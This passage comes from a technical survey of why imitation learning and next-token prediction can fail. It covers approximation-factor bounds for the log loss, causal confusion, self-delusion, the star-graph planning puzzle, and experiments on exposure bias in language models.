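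Two changes make the log loss more robust. One removes the division by d by splitting the data, training separate models on several of the parts, and using the ρ-estimator on the remaining data to choose among them. Choosing takes little computation because there are only about four models for a failure probability of 5%.

The other change removes W, but it needs the expert's own probabilities, which are available when the expert is a teacher model. The loss for each token becomes

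−ln[(1 − λ) × model's probability + λ × expert's probability]

With 10,000 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens each, Rohatgi and colleagues' setting for λ is one in ten billion. Even a share this small prevents the model's log loss on any token from exceeding the expert's by more than 23 nats. After these repairs, the factor is still about H, apart from logarithmic terms.

Rohatgi and colleagues then prove that no method of this general type can do much better. Their proof covers any learner that fixes its behaviour at each step using only the expert's behaviour up to that step and its own earlier choices. If every step has its own parameters, this includes minimising any sum of per-token losses, as well as Ross and Bagnell's forward training. The learner must make its early choices without information about which of them will fit the later steps. In the worst case, its squared Hellinger distance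 from the expert is larger than the best possible by a factor proportional to H, even though it is given the expert's exact probabilities.

This result is weaker in practice than it sounds. The proof's model class shares no parameters between steps, unlike any standard language model, and OPT in the construction is 2⁻ᴴ. For 100 steps that is about 10⁻³⁰, and multiplying it by 100 still gives an error too small to detect. The coin-flip example is better evidence about the log loss itself, because its parameter is shared between steps and its learned model is visibly wrong.

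Another efficient method might still avoid the factor of H. To study this, Rohatgi and colleagues use autoregressive linear models, in which a fixed formula turns each pair of prefix and possible next token into d numbers, called features. The model multiplies these by d learned weights, adds up the results to get a total for each possible token, and converts the totals into probabilities. This resembles training only the last layer of a language model and freezing everything below it. If such a model can match the expert, minimizing the log loss is an efficient way to learn it.

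If the models cannot fit their data, no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant, or even to certain functions that grow more slowly than any fixed power of H. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise is hard. Each string's label in that problem depends on whether a secret subset of its bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and the task is to find the subset even though some labels are wrong. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the difficulty of this task. The result holds even if the algorithm may output a program of a different form from the models, but not if it has access to the expert's probabilities, as in distillation.

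Between these limits, Rohatgi and colleagues found a way to trade computing time for accuracy when the vocabulary has only two tokens. Their algorithm learns the sequence in blocks of K tokens, applying a version of the ρ-estimator to each. It achieves a factor of about H/K, which is about 100 for a 1,000-token sequence in blocks of ten. The data and computing time needed rise so steeply with K that only short blocks are feasible.

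### A factor of √H

Rohatgi and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve a factor such as √H. In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues showed that one can for autoregressive linear models with a two-token vocabulary and bounded weights and features. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and returns a model from the class. Its factor is at most a constant times the smaller of √H and d, the number of weights. For sequences of 10,000 tokens, √H is 100.

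A few training sequences that even a good model fits poorly can have enormous gradients, as the rare context does in the coin-flip example. The algorithm gives such sequences less weight. This also weakens the loss's information about which way to move, so the algorithm adds back the ordinary gradient multiplied by a small number, τ. If a fraction α of the sequences are fitted this poorly and each sequence has H tokens, the error has one part of about α/τ and another of about τHα. Raising τ shrinks the first part and enlarges the second. They are equal at τ = 1/√H, where each is about √H × α. For 10,000 tokens, τ is 0.01 and each part is about 100α.

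The factor applies only to what Jiang and colleagues call excess mass, the total amount by which the expert's probabilities for sequences exceed twice the model's. If some model in the class never underestimates a sequence by more than a factor of two, the algorithm's error is within a constant multiple of that model's, at any length. The factor's effect therefore depends on whether the class underestimates a few sequences badly or many slightly.

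They also prove a matching lower bound. No polynomial-time method that returns a model from the class can guarantee a factor growing more slowly than √H for every number of weights, unless every problem in NP (those whose solutions a computer can check quickly) has a fast randomised algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt.

The proof turns a labelling puzzle on a graph into a learning problem, with the labels as the model's parameters. If the puzzle has a solution, some model fits the sequences well. If every labelling violates most of the rules, every model's token probabilities are off by about 1/√H in a fixed share of contexts. Over H tokens, this shifts the number of ones by about one standard deviation, much as in the coin-flip example. A learner with a smaller factor could therefore tell the two cases apart, which is known to be as hard as any problem in NP.

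This argument needs the restriction to models from the class. The right answer in the hard problems depends on a sign that appears in the context, and a program outside the class could read it directly. It is still unknown whether efficient methods without this restriction can beat √H in general.

### The same model under a different measure

Xu, Yuan and Zhan reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (May 2026). They measured error by the joint KL divergence from the expert to the model over whole sequences. For the ordinary log loss with bounded probability ratios, they proved that the approximation factor can be brought as close to 1 as desired, at any sequence length. They describe the growth that Rohatgi and colleagues found as an artifact of the error measure.

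The reason is the chain rule, which makes minimising the log loss equivalent to minimising the joint KL divergence. Squared Hellinger distance has no such exact rule, and the sum of the distances at each step can be up to H times the distance between whole sequences. In the coin-flip example with θ = 0 and H = 10,000, the distances at each step add up to 0.59, but the distance between whole sequences is 0.0002.

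In the joint KL results, the horizon H appears in the statistical error instead. Xu and colleagues show that this error grows in proportion to H/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and that no method that chooses a model from the class can avoid this growth in the worst case. Sequences twice as long need twice as many demonstrations for the same total divergence. For squared Hellinger distance with shared parameters, the statistical error does not grow with H. Xu and colleagues prefer the KL result because more data reduces statistical error but not approximation error.

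The results are compatible because each compares the learned model with a different best model. Jiang and colleagues point out that in their example every model has a KL divergence of at least 0.31 nats, while the smallest squared Hellinger distance falls in proportion to 1/H. Minimizing the log loss gives θ = 1. This model has the lowest KL divergence available, so its KL factor is exactly 1, but its Hellinger factor is about 300. A factor near 1 is reassuring only if the lowest available divergence is small.

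Xu and colleagues also use Pinsker's inequality to turn their bound into a limit on the loss of reward. For θ = 1 the divergence is 0.44 nats, so the probability of any event can be off by at most 0.47. The largest actual error is 0.20, so the limit holds. It would still be a poor basis for choosing a model, because the divergence is higher for θ = 0, at 0.69 nats, even though no event's probability is then off by more than 0.0001.

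The better measure depends on what the model is for. In data compression, the KL divergence is the average number of extra nats needed to store a sequence. The extra storage is 0.63 bits with θ = 1 and one bit with θ = 0, so the log loss selects the better model. When people judge finished sequences by a score with a fixed range, such as whether a proof is valid, squared Hellinger or total variation distance is more relevant, and θ = 0 is far better. So calling the growth an artifact goes too far for text generation, where a reader could detect the difference between the two models.

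Neither measure is decisive in every case. If the rare context were a medical emergency and each correct token helped, raising the share of correct tokens from 50% to 73% might well justify slightly biased coin flips elsewhere.

### Training on whole sequences

If per-token losses are the obstacle, one alternative is to train on a score for the whole sequence, as in the energy-based models that LeCun favours. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows that supervised learning of autoregressive and energy-based models is equivalent in function space, meaning when either model can represent any function. Switching to an energy-based model therefore does not by itself change the target of maximum-likelihood training.

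The equivalence leaves out the limits that cause misspecification. With Cao and Vempala's prime-factor sentence, for example, a program that scores the finished sentence can easily multiply the factors and compare the product with the number, but a token-by-token model that assigns the same probabilities has to find the factors. So two models can be equivalent as functions even though one would need a vastly larger network. Using a whole-sequence scorer doesn't remove the difficulty, because generating text still requires a search for a sentence that scores well.

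The same five researchers studied the practical side in a November 2026 paper, *On the difficulty of sequence-level supervised learning for autoregressive language models*. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a study of sequence-level objectives evaluated on sequences the model decodes itself. These objectives address a different gap from the one in the coin-flip example, where decoding from the model's own prefixes changes nothing.

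The choice between tokens and whole sequences also arises in on-policy distillation. The token-level version compares teacher and student one prefix at a time. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls this approach myopic. The sequence-level version minimises the reverse KL divergence over complete outputs. This amounts to reinforcement learning with the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's as the reward, so the training signal for an early token also depends on the text that follows it.

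### From worst cases to large networks

The coin-flip example disproves the claim that, given enough data and perfect optimisation, training with the log loss will always produce the best generator in a model class. It does not show how often large networks run into the problem. Their billions of parameters may let them treat a rare context separately without disturbing a common one. The hardness proofs concern fixed features and targets built from difficult puzzles, while neural networks learn their own features, mostly from text that people wrote to be understood.

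The approximation factor may also be the wrong measure for language models. Squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 2, so a factor of H can have its full effect only if OPT is below 2/H. For long texts, OPT is probably much larger. Suppose the best model's squared Hellinger distance from human writers is 0.01 at each token, and the tokens are independent. Over 1,000 tokens the distance is then 1.99, nearly the maximum, and even a constant factor would guarantee nothing. A statistician could almost always tell the two sources apart, though the model's text might be sensible. Rohatgi and colleagues themselves doubt that this notion of misspecification is meaningful for language-model pre-training, and they call for one that still gives useful guarantees when OPT is large.

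Cao and Vempala offer an alternative that does not require the model class to contain the expert. They consider recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a working memory forward. A test is a small network of the same kind that takes a prefix and the next k tokens and outputs yes or no, for example according to whether a line of arithmetic is correct. A model passes a test if, averaged over positions in real documents, the test outputs yes at nearly the same rate for the model's continuations as for the real ones. They prove that minimising the next-token loss over large enough networks produces a model that passes every test up to a chosen size.

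The proof shows how to improve the model using any test that can tell its text from real text. Suppose a test on windows of k tokens has an advantage of a, meaning that it answers yes at rates that differ by a between the two kinds of text. Making the continuations it flags less likely then lowers the loss by at least a²/(4k) per token. A somewhat larger network can make this correction itself. So if enlarging the network no longer lowers the loss by that much, no such test exists, even though no tests were specified during training. For an advantage of 10% on windows of 100 tokens, the threshold is 0.000025 nats per token.

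This is a good argument against treating misspecification as fixed, because developers can enlarge a network until further growth brings little benefit. The required size doesn't depend on the document's length. But the windows always follow real text, so the guarantee doesn't cover predictions that follow thousands of tokens of the model's own output. The network's running time can also grow exponentially with k. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest loss for a given size, which nobody can ensure in practice.

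Short windows can also miss an error that accumulates. In 100 tokens from the common context of the coin-flip example, the learned model produces 50.25 ones on average instead of 50, with a standard deviation of 5. The best possible test on that window has an advantage of about 2%, compared with 20% on all 10,000 tokens.

Some experimental evidence comes from *Rationally Linearized MLPs* (2026), which makes a language model less able to match its original by replacing some of its layers with an approximation, then measures how much accuracy it loses. Before any further training, accuracy fell by 3% on school mathematics problems with outputs of about 1,500 tokens, and by 41% on competition problems with outputs of about 16,000 tokens. A constant risk of going wrong, between two and four in 100,000 per token, roughly accounts for both figures.

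Competition problems are also harder, so length may not be the whole cause. The comparison between approximations is more informative. The estimated risk per token rose when more layers were replaced and fell when the same number of layers were replaced more accurately, as expected if a poor fit makes long outputs fail. Distillation afterwards mainly removed the part of the loss that grew with length, so at least some of the misfit came from insufficient training rather than a limit on what the replacement layers could represent.

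## The case that demonstrations hide what the model needs to learn

A recording shows what an expert did, but not why. It may omit what the expert was reacting to, or something the expert knew. It also gives the steps of an answer in the order the expert wrote them, which may not be the order the expert worked them out. A model can then learn a rule that predicts the recorded steps very well but fails as soon as the model acts for itself. In some cases neither more recordings nor a larger model would correct the rule.

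### Mistaking an effect for a cause

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem by comparing two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well. The first drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light stays off until the car brakes.

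Causal confusion means relying on something that accompanies the expert's action in the recordings but does not cause it. The expert's previous action is a common example. Suppose a recording of 1,000 steps has five periods of braking, each 20 steps long. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only when a period starts or ends, which is ten times, or 1% of steps. When the policy drives the car, the previous action is its own, so if it starts without braking, it never brakes. A policy that responds to the road but is wrong on 2% of steps has a higher error rate on the recordings but drives much more safely.

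To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of five simulated tasks. In three Atari games, they printed a symbol for that action on the screen. They trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations, with and without this information. All the networks had almost no error on held-out recordings. The reward of networks without the previous action approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while networks with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network given the previous action had the lower held-out loss but earned less reward.

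They also cite Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's past positions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The policy with more information predicted the recordings better but drove worse. Its collision counts had a spread of 5.7 around an average of 6.5, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Wang and colleagues did not attribute this result to causal confusion.

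De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to test which inputs matter. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs switched off, so that it contains a policy for every subset. They then run some of these policies in the task and favour the inputs that go with high rewards. In a simulated hopping robot and a task of driving a car up a hill, this recovered most of the lost performance within tens of trial runs. In a second version, they instead ask the expert about states where the policies disagree. This needed far fewer answers than DAgger on those two tasks but did not work on the Atari games.

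### Three regimes of covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues, in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that these failures occur but reject de Haan and colleagues' explanation. De Haan and colleagues treat the previous state and action as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together although neither affects the other. But the learner can observe both the previous state and the previous action. If a learner sees everything relevant and the recordings cover every combination of inputs, a flexible enough model will learn the right rule from unlimited data. Spencer and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to limited data or a misspecified model. The result is covariate shift, in which the inputs in use differ from those in training, and feedback from the learner's own actions makes the shift worse.

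In the braking example, watching the road and copying the last action lead to different actions in only ten of 1,000 steps. With enough of those steps, a model that can see pedestrians will learn to react to them, but if its camera misses them, copying may remain the best strategy however many recordings it has.

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes. In the table, ε, H and the recoverability constant u have the same meanings as in the earlier bounds, and C is the largest factor by which the learner visits any state more often than the expert does.

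| Regime | Can the model class match the expert? | Does the expert visit all the learner's states? | Extra cost of behavioural cloning | What is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Falls to zero with enough data | More recordings |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if only rarely | At most the smaller of CuHε and H²ε | Recordings and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | Up to H²ε | An expert on call |

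For the middle regime they propose a family of methods called ALICE. The simplest runs the learner in a simulator, estimates how much more or less often it reaches each recorded state than the expert did, and weights the recorded examples accordingly. The training loss then counts each state as often as the learner reaches it, with no new queries to the expert. With H = 1,000, ε = 0.0001, C = 20 and u = 1, the bound for cloning is 2. The bound for ALICE is 0.1 if the reweighted error is equally low and the estimated weights are exact.

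Spencer and colleagues also found that most standard benchmarks belong to the easy regime. With 25 expert recordings, plain cloning scored 5,349 on a walking task where the expert scored 5,496, and it equalled the expert on a pole-balancing task. They got reasonable results by optimising harder and changing the model class where other researchers, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported poor results for cloning. These findings are a serious objection to reading the earlier experiments as proof of a fundamental limit. But because cloning already did so well on these benchmarks, Spencer and colleagues could not use them to show that ALICE improves on it.

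The problem has nevertheless persisted in robotics. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses policies that repeat the previous action and offers a remedy that needs no trial runs. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl, which works until somebody moves the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked during the demonstrations to steer the network towards the relevant parts of the image.

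*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026) still called the problem, under whatever name, a "standing hazard" of imitation learning. Large general-purpose robot models have it too. Some tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction, and the actions of many hardly change when the wording of the instruction does. Querying the expert, as in DAgger, is a general remedy but a laborious one, and otherwise each case has needed its own fix. The paper also describes a component that can reproduce part of its training target exactly by copying its input. No amount of data removes this shortcut, because copying is the exact solution to the imitation problem there.

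Spencer and colleagues agree that a truly hidden common cause would do harm even with unlimited data. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the brake light as an example of this problem. A hazard makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. If the learner's inputs don't show the hazard, the light in the recordings is real evidence of one, but when the policy is driving, the light is evidence only that the policy has already braked. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) studies how to work out which recorded variables an imitator can safely use when there are hidden causes. This requires a diagram of what affects what, which recordings alone do not generally supply.

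### Taking one's own guess as evidence

The hidden cause may be the expert's own knowledge. *Shaking the foundations*, a DeepMind report by Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), gives an example with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. The expert has been told which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from recordings that include which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert was told.

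Half the recordings are therefore "box 1, prize" and half are "box 2, prize". A model that fits them perfectly opens each box half the time, and after opening either one, it predicts a prize with certainty. No further training on these recordings could lower its loss. Yet when the model chooses the box, it finds a frog half the time.

The model's certainty follows from Bayes' rule, which weighs each possible location by how likely the expert would have been to open box 1:

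P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

This inference is correct if the expert opened the box, because the expert's choice depended on where the prize was. But the model chose at random, so its choice carries no information about the prize. Ortega and colleagues use the term "self-delusion" for the error of treating the model's own choice as evidence.

The calculation above conditions on the action, which means treating it as evidence like any other observed fact. To intervene is to treat the action as set from outside, which the notation do(·) marks. The factors for how likely the expert was to choose the action then drop out, and the original odds remain:

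P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = ½

What the model finds in the box is still evidence, because the world produced it. Ortega and colleagues therefore have the model condition on its observations and treat its own actions as interventions.

The guarantee of Foster and colleagues does not apply here, because it assumes an expert whose choices depend only on a state that the learner also sees. Self-delusion also requires something outside the model that responds to its choices, such as a real box, a software tool or a user. A model that wrote both the choice and the outcome would produce "box 1, prize" and "box 2, prize" equally often, as in the recordings.

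Repeated choices make the problem worse. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that imitates this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it conditions on its own pull, the pull counts six to one in favour of arm 3 over any other arm, and the failure counts only three to one against. The probability that arm 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%. If the model treats its pull as an intervention, only the failure counts, and the probability falls to 8%. After five failures in a row on arm 3, the probability is 89% if the model conditions on its pulls and 0.1% if it treats them as interventions.

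With conditioning, the model settled on the best arm in one of three sample runs of 20 pulls and mostly pulled a wrong arm in the other two. With intervening, it was mainly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic shows why conditioning gets stuck on a wrong arm.

Intervening is easy when the probabilities are known, but a trained network only outputs a prediction. Ortega and colleagues propose a training procedure called counterfactual teaching.

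1. The model predicts the expert's next action, then samples an action from its own prediction and carries it out.
2. An expert who knows the hidden fact states what they would have done, and the model's loss depends on the probability it gave to that action.
3. The model's own action goes into the history, and the world responds to it. The model learns to predict the response in the ordinary way.

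Because the sampled actions do not depend on the hidden fact, the model learns that they carry no information about it. The procedure resembles DAgger but serves another purpose. DAgger becomes less useful as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, whereas self-delusion remains regardless of model size or amount of data. Ordinary recordings cannot supply the teaching signal, because once the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and the recording does not include the hidden fact needed to work out the expert's next answer. Ortega and colleagues left training from recordings alone as an open problem.

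A hypothetical fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu illustrates the risk for language models. A user corrects it twice, and each time it agrees that the menu is tacos, then goes back to cheeseburgers when asked again. The people who wrote its training text usually knew the menu they were describing, so a statement in the prefix is good evidence of what is on the menu, unless the model wrote it. If the user's messages or a tool's output already reveal the hidden fact, the model's own words add little, and conditioning on them gives nearly the same prediction as intervening on them. The danger is greatest when the model has to guess and gets little informative feedback.

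### A puzzle with one hard step

A recorded answer can also hide the order in which somebody had to work it out. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a path-finding puzzle to isolate this problem. The puzzle uses a star-shaped graph, with several paths of equal length leading out from a central node. The model receives the central node, a goal at the end of one path, and a shuffled list of the graph's links, and must write out the path from the centre to the goal.

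For example, suppose two paths lead out from node 7, one through 3 and 9 to 4, and the other through 8 and 1 to 6. If the goal is 4, the answer is 7, 3, 9, 4. The only difficult step is choosing between 3 and 8. The simplest method is to work backwards from 4, since only 9 leads to 4, only 3 leads to 9, and only 7 leads to 3.

Under teacher forcing, the model never has to search back from the goal to predict the later steps. To predict 9, it receives 7 and 3 and only has to look up the link that starts at 3. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once a model can look up links, nearly all the steps are easy and teach it nothing about searching backward.

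The loss may then be low even if the model often fails. For example, suppose there are two paths of 20 nodes each, and a model follows links perfectly but guesses the first step. On recorded prefixes it predicts 97% of the 19 steps correctly, with an average loss of 0.036 nats. When it generates the whole path itself, it reaches the right goal half the time.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the results for the largest, a pre-trained GPT-2. Path lengths include the central node.

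| Graph | Guessing | Standard training | Teacherless training | Reversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

In teacherless training, dummy tokens replace the revealed part of the answer, so the model must predict every node from the graph alone and cannot look up the next link. On some graphs, the largest of three models learned the nodes nearest the goal first and worked backwards. On others, it could not fit the training data. The two smaller models, trained from scratch, almost always failed. Reversing the answer, so that the model starts from the goal, removes the hard choice, and all three models solved nearly every type of graph this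 way.

Further tests support the explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a randomly chosen first node, the models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. They also trained GPT-2 to predict only the first node, which rules out the cheat, and it still guessed. The model needs the later nodes in training because they could teach it the intermediate steps of the search. Without those nodes, it must get the whole search right before its answers improve at all. If each of five steps had ten candidate operations, for instance, it would have to find one combination among 100,000.

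### Why the star graph is not a case of drift

On the star graph, the models make their mistake at the first choice, before drift can begin, because the prefix at that point is the same in training and in use. They can then continue accurately from their own output. Given the correct first node, a small model completed paths of up to 40 nodes with very few errors. LeCun's exponential argument describes the opposite situation, in which each step has only a small chance of error but the chance of failure grows with length.

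DAgger would not help either, because it would collect expert answers for states along the wrong path but would not change the training label for the first step.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no checking program added afterwards could rescue such a model. That conclusion is too strong for the star graph, where a program could discard paths that end at the wrong node and have the model try again. With two paths, this takes two attempts on average. But in a graph with a two-way choice at each of 20 steps, a model that guessed every time would need about a million.

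### Better data, larger models and other objectives

Later work shows that models can learn the puzzle through standard training under slightly different conditions. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) trained small models with several modifications. Some hid or replaced part of the revealed path, and others used graphs of different lengths or sometimes asked for a node partway along a path. Each made the puzzle learnable on small graphs, but none kept working as the graphs grew. Several worked even though they left the cheat available. Frydenlund argues that all the modifications expose the model to shorter versions of the same search, from which it can build up the full one. If so, the cheat is only part of the problem.

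In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) also got next-token models to solve star graphs, by training them on up to 50 million examples and including the graph description in the loss. The number of examples needed rose steeply with graph size. It rose much more slowly for diffusion models, which can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order and learned to start from the goal. When both kinds of model wrote the path backwards, they needed similar amounts of data, so the difference seems to come from the order of the steps.

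Larger models help less than one might expect. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked models to give only the first node on the path, with no written working. They counted a model as reaching a search depth if it did detectably better than chance at that depth.

| Model | Deepest search |
|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 5 steps |
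| GPT-5.4, given examples in the prompt, with reasoning switched off | 7 steps |

Size did help with the number of paths, as much larger models easily solved ten-path graphs that the tiny model could not. The limit on depth comes mostly from what models learn during training. Models trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but some of those trained on five steps could manage up to eight. Models allowed to write out the backward search before answering solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 training updates.

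Changing the objective can also remove the failure. In multi-token prediction, extra outputs predict several future tokens from the same prefix. In the example above, the model would have to predict both 3 and 9 after seeing only 7, and it cannot look up 9 without knowing 3. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models this way in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, but had them generate one token at a time as usual. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, predicting two tokens ahead gave 100% accuracy with 500,000 examples, while next-token training stayed at 50% regardless of the amount of data.

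Huang and colleagues still gave their models the recorded prefix during training, so their fix does not require giving up teacher forcing. They proved that, in a simplified two-layer network, the extra output gives the first layer a clear signal for finding the goal, and the second layer can then find the node before the goal.

They also tried a graph that branches at every step, where looking up the next link is never enough. Next-token training improved with more data there, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. The benefit of multi-token training varied widely on other problems. In Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 60% to 65% when the model predicted seven tokens ahead. On logic puzzles whose values must satisfy many conditions at once, it rose from 10% to 87%.

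It is less clear how often ordinary text poses this problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest the example of a novelist who decides that a character is a double agent before writing the early chapter in which that character betrays a friend. A model trained on the finished novel can predict the later revelation from the betrayal, and might never learn to plan the betrayal around the secret. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test this. Frydenlund thinks extending the argument to complex tasks is unfounded, or at least very limited, because small changes made the original puzzle learnable. Real text also varies in length and difficulty and sometimes includes the author's intermediate steps, so it may provide the easier versions of a problem that the star graph was designed to exclude.

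## Do language models drift when they read their own output?

A policy that drifts can do very badly, and a model can also fail without drifting, as on the star graph. Since 2019 researchers have tried to measure how much real language models drift, usually by changing the prefix a model reads and examining what it writes next. Early results disagreed, partly because researchers used different decoding methods, which are rules for choosing tokens from a model's predicted probabilities.

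### Why the most probable text repeats itself

Repetition was the best-known fault of early language models. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) studied it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They used GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters, to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a real web document.

"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" compared several decoding methods. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Beam search keeps several partial continuations and looks for the one with the highest overall probability. Pure sampling draws each token from the model's full distribution. Nucleus sampling, which the paper introduced, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%.

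A passage counted as repetitive if it ended with at least three copies of the same phrase. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token, so it is low when the model gives the text's tokens high probabilities.

| Source of the text | Repetitive passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.7% | 1.5 |
| Beam search, 16 continuations | 28.9% | 1.5 |
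| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.7 |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 0.36% | 13.1 |

The loops under greedy decoding are weak evidence that teacher forcing is at fault, because even a perfect model can produce them. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, although its probability is less than one in 10²². Greedy decoding from a perfect model of the coin would produce this sequence every time, while sampling would give about 60 heads. Human text is also far from the most probable text, since people rarely choose the most predictable word for long.

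Repetition does involve feedback. Holtzman and colleagues found that each time GPT-2 repeated a phrase, the probability of another repetition went up. This happened with the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. Sampling can leave such a loop by drawing a different token, but greedy decoding can't because it always picks the most probable one.

Pure sampling avoided the loops but produced incoherent text. The text's perplexity was also much higher than that of human writing, whereas the two would be about equal if the model matched human writing exactly. Holtzman and colleagues blame the tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together receive too much probability. If unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of 1% at each step, 87% of 200-token passages will contain at least one, and the model must then continue from an odd prefix, which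 would be drift under ordinary sampling. But the high perplexity could also mean that the model spread its probabilities too widely from the start, and an average over whole passages cannot distinguish these explanations.

### Swapping the prefix

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested for drift more directly in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, later renamed *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*. They trained a 16-layer Transformer on about 50 million words of Wikipedia and set aside as many again for comparison. In each test, they took 20 tokens from a real article, added a prefix of 20 to 60 tokens that either continued the article or came from the model, and had the model write 20 more. If the model's own output made it drift, these last tokens should have been worse after its own prefix than after the real one, and the gap should have widened as the prefix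 got longer.

The gap was very small and did not widen. Standard scores, which mostly count word sequences shared with real text, were at most about 1% better after real prefixes than after model-written ones, and prefixes of 80 and 100 tokens gave similar results. Human raters judged 250 continuations in each condition and put the gap at about 1% for quality and 3% for consistency with the context. The 3% may be too high, because a poor prefix makes consistency harder to judge.

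Heavier damage did lower scores, which were 6% to 10% higher after real prefixes than after the same prefixes with their words shuffled. But this difference shrank as the model wrote more, an effect He and colleagues call self-recovery.

The researchers also ran a version in which the true probabilities were known. They used one trained model as the source of all the text and trained a smaller model on its output. The distance between the two models' next-token predictions was 1% to 3% larger after the smaller model's own prefixes than after the source's, compared with nearly 90% larger after shuffled prefixes.

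He and colleagues argue that severe exposure bias is unlikely because the log loss makes a model less likely to produce rare prefixes, as in the typing-error example. This protection is incomplete, since the models that LeBrun and colleagues trained still gave damaged sequences too much probability.

The tests have limits too. A model that ignored its prefix altogether would pass them, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The smaller model in the second experiment also fitted its source poorly, with a perplexity of 84 on real Wikipedia text compared with the source's 24. Its errors on good prefixes were therefore already large, so any additional error looks small as a percentage. Another limit is that 100 tokens is only about a paragraph.

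### Adding up the error

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion using longer texts and Ross and Bagnell's theory. They had the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages to a maximum of 512 tokens. A second GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, served as the expert. At each position, they measured the KL divergence from the expert's next-token prediction to the model's.

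If errors did not accumulate, the total error over a generated text would be its length times the average error per token on real text. The table shows how far the actual total exceeded this, and what percentage of four-token sequences were repeats. In human text, 3% of four-token sequences were repeats.

| Decoding method | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 5 continuations | 70% | 81% |
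| Greedy decoding | 61% | 90% |
| Nucleus sampling, 94% | 49% | 22% |
| Pure sampling | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling from the 100 most probable tokens | 35% | 17% |
| Sampling with flattened probabilities | 25% | 16% |

(For greedy decoding, Arora and colleagues also give a figure of over 70%.)

The excess grew almost in proportion to length, so the total error grew faster than length. Arora and colleagues call this growth near-quadratic and see it as confirming the theory. But the total error was far below the worst case. An excess of 61% makes the total 1.6 times what it would be without accumulation, while the quadratic bound allows about 500 times for texts of this length.

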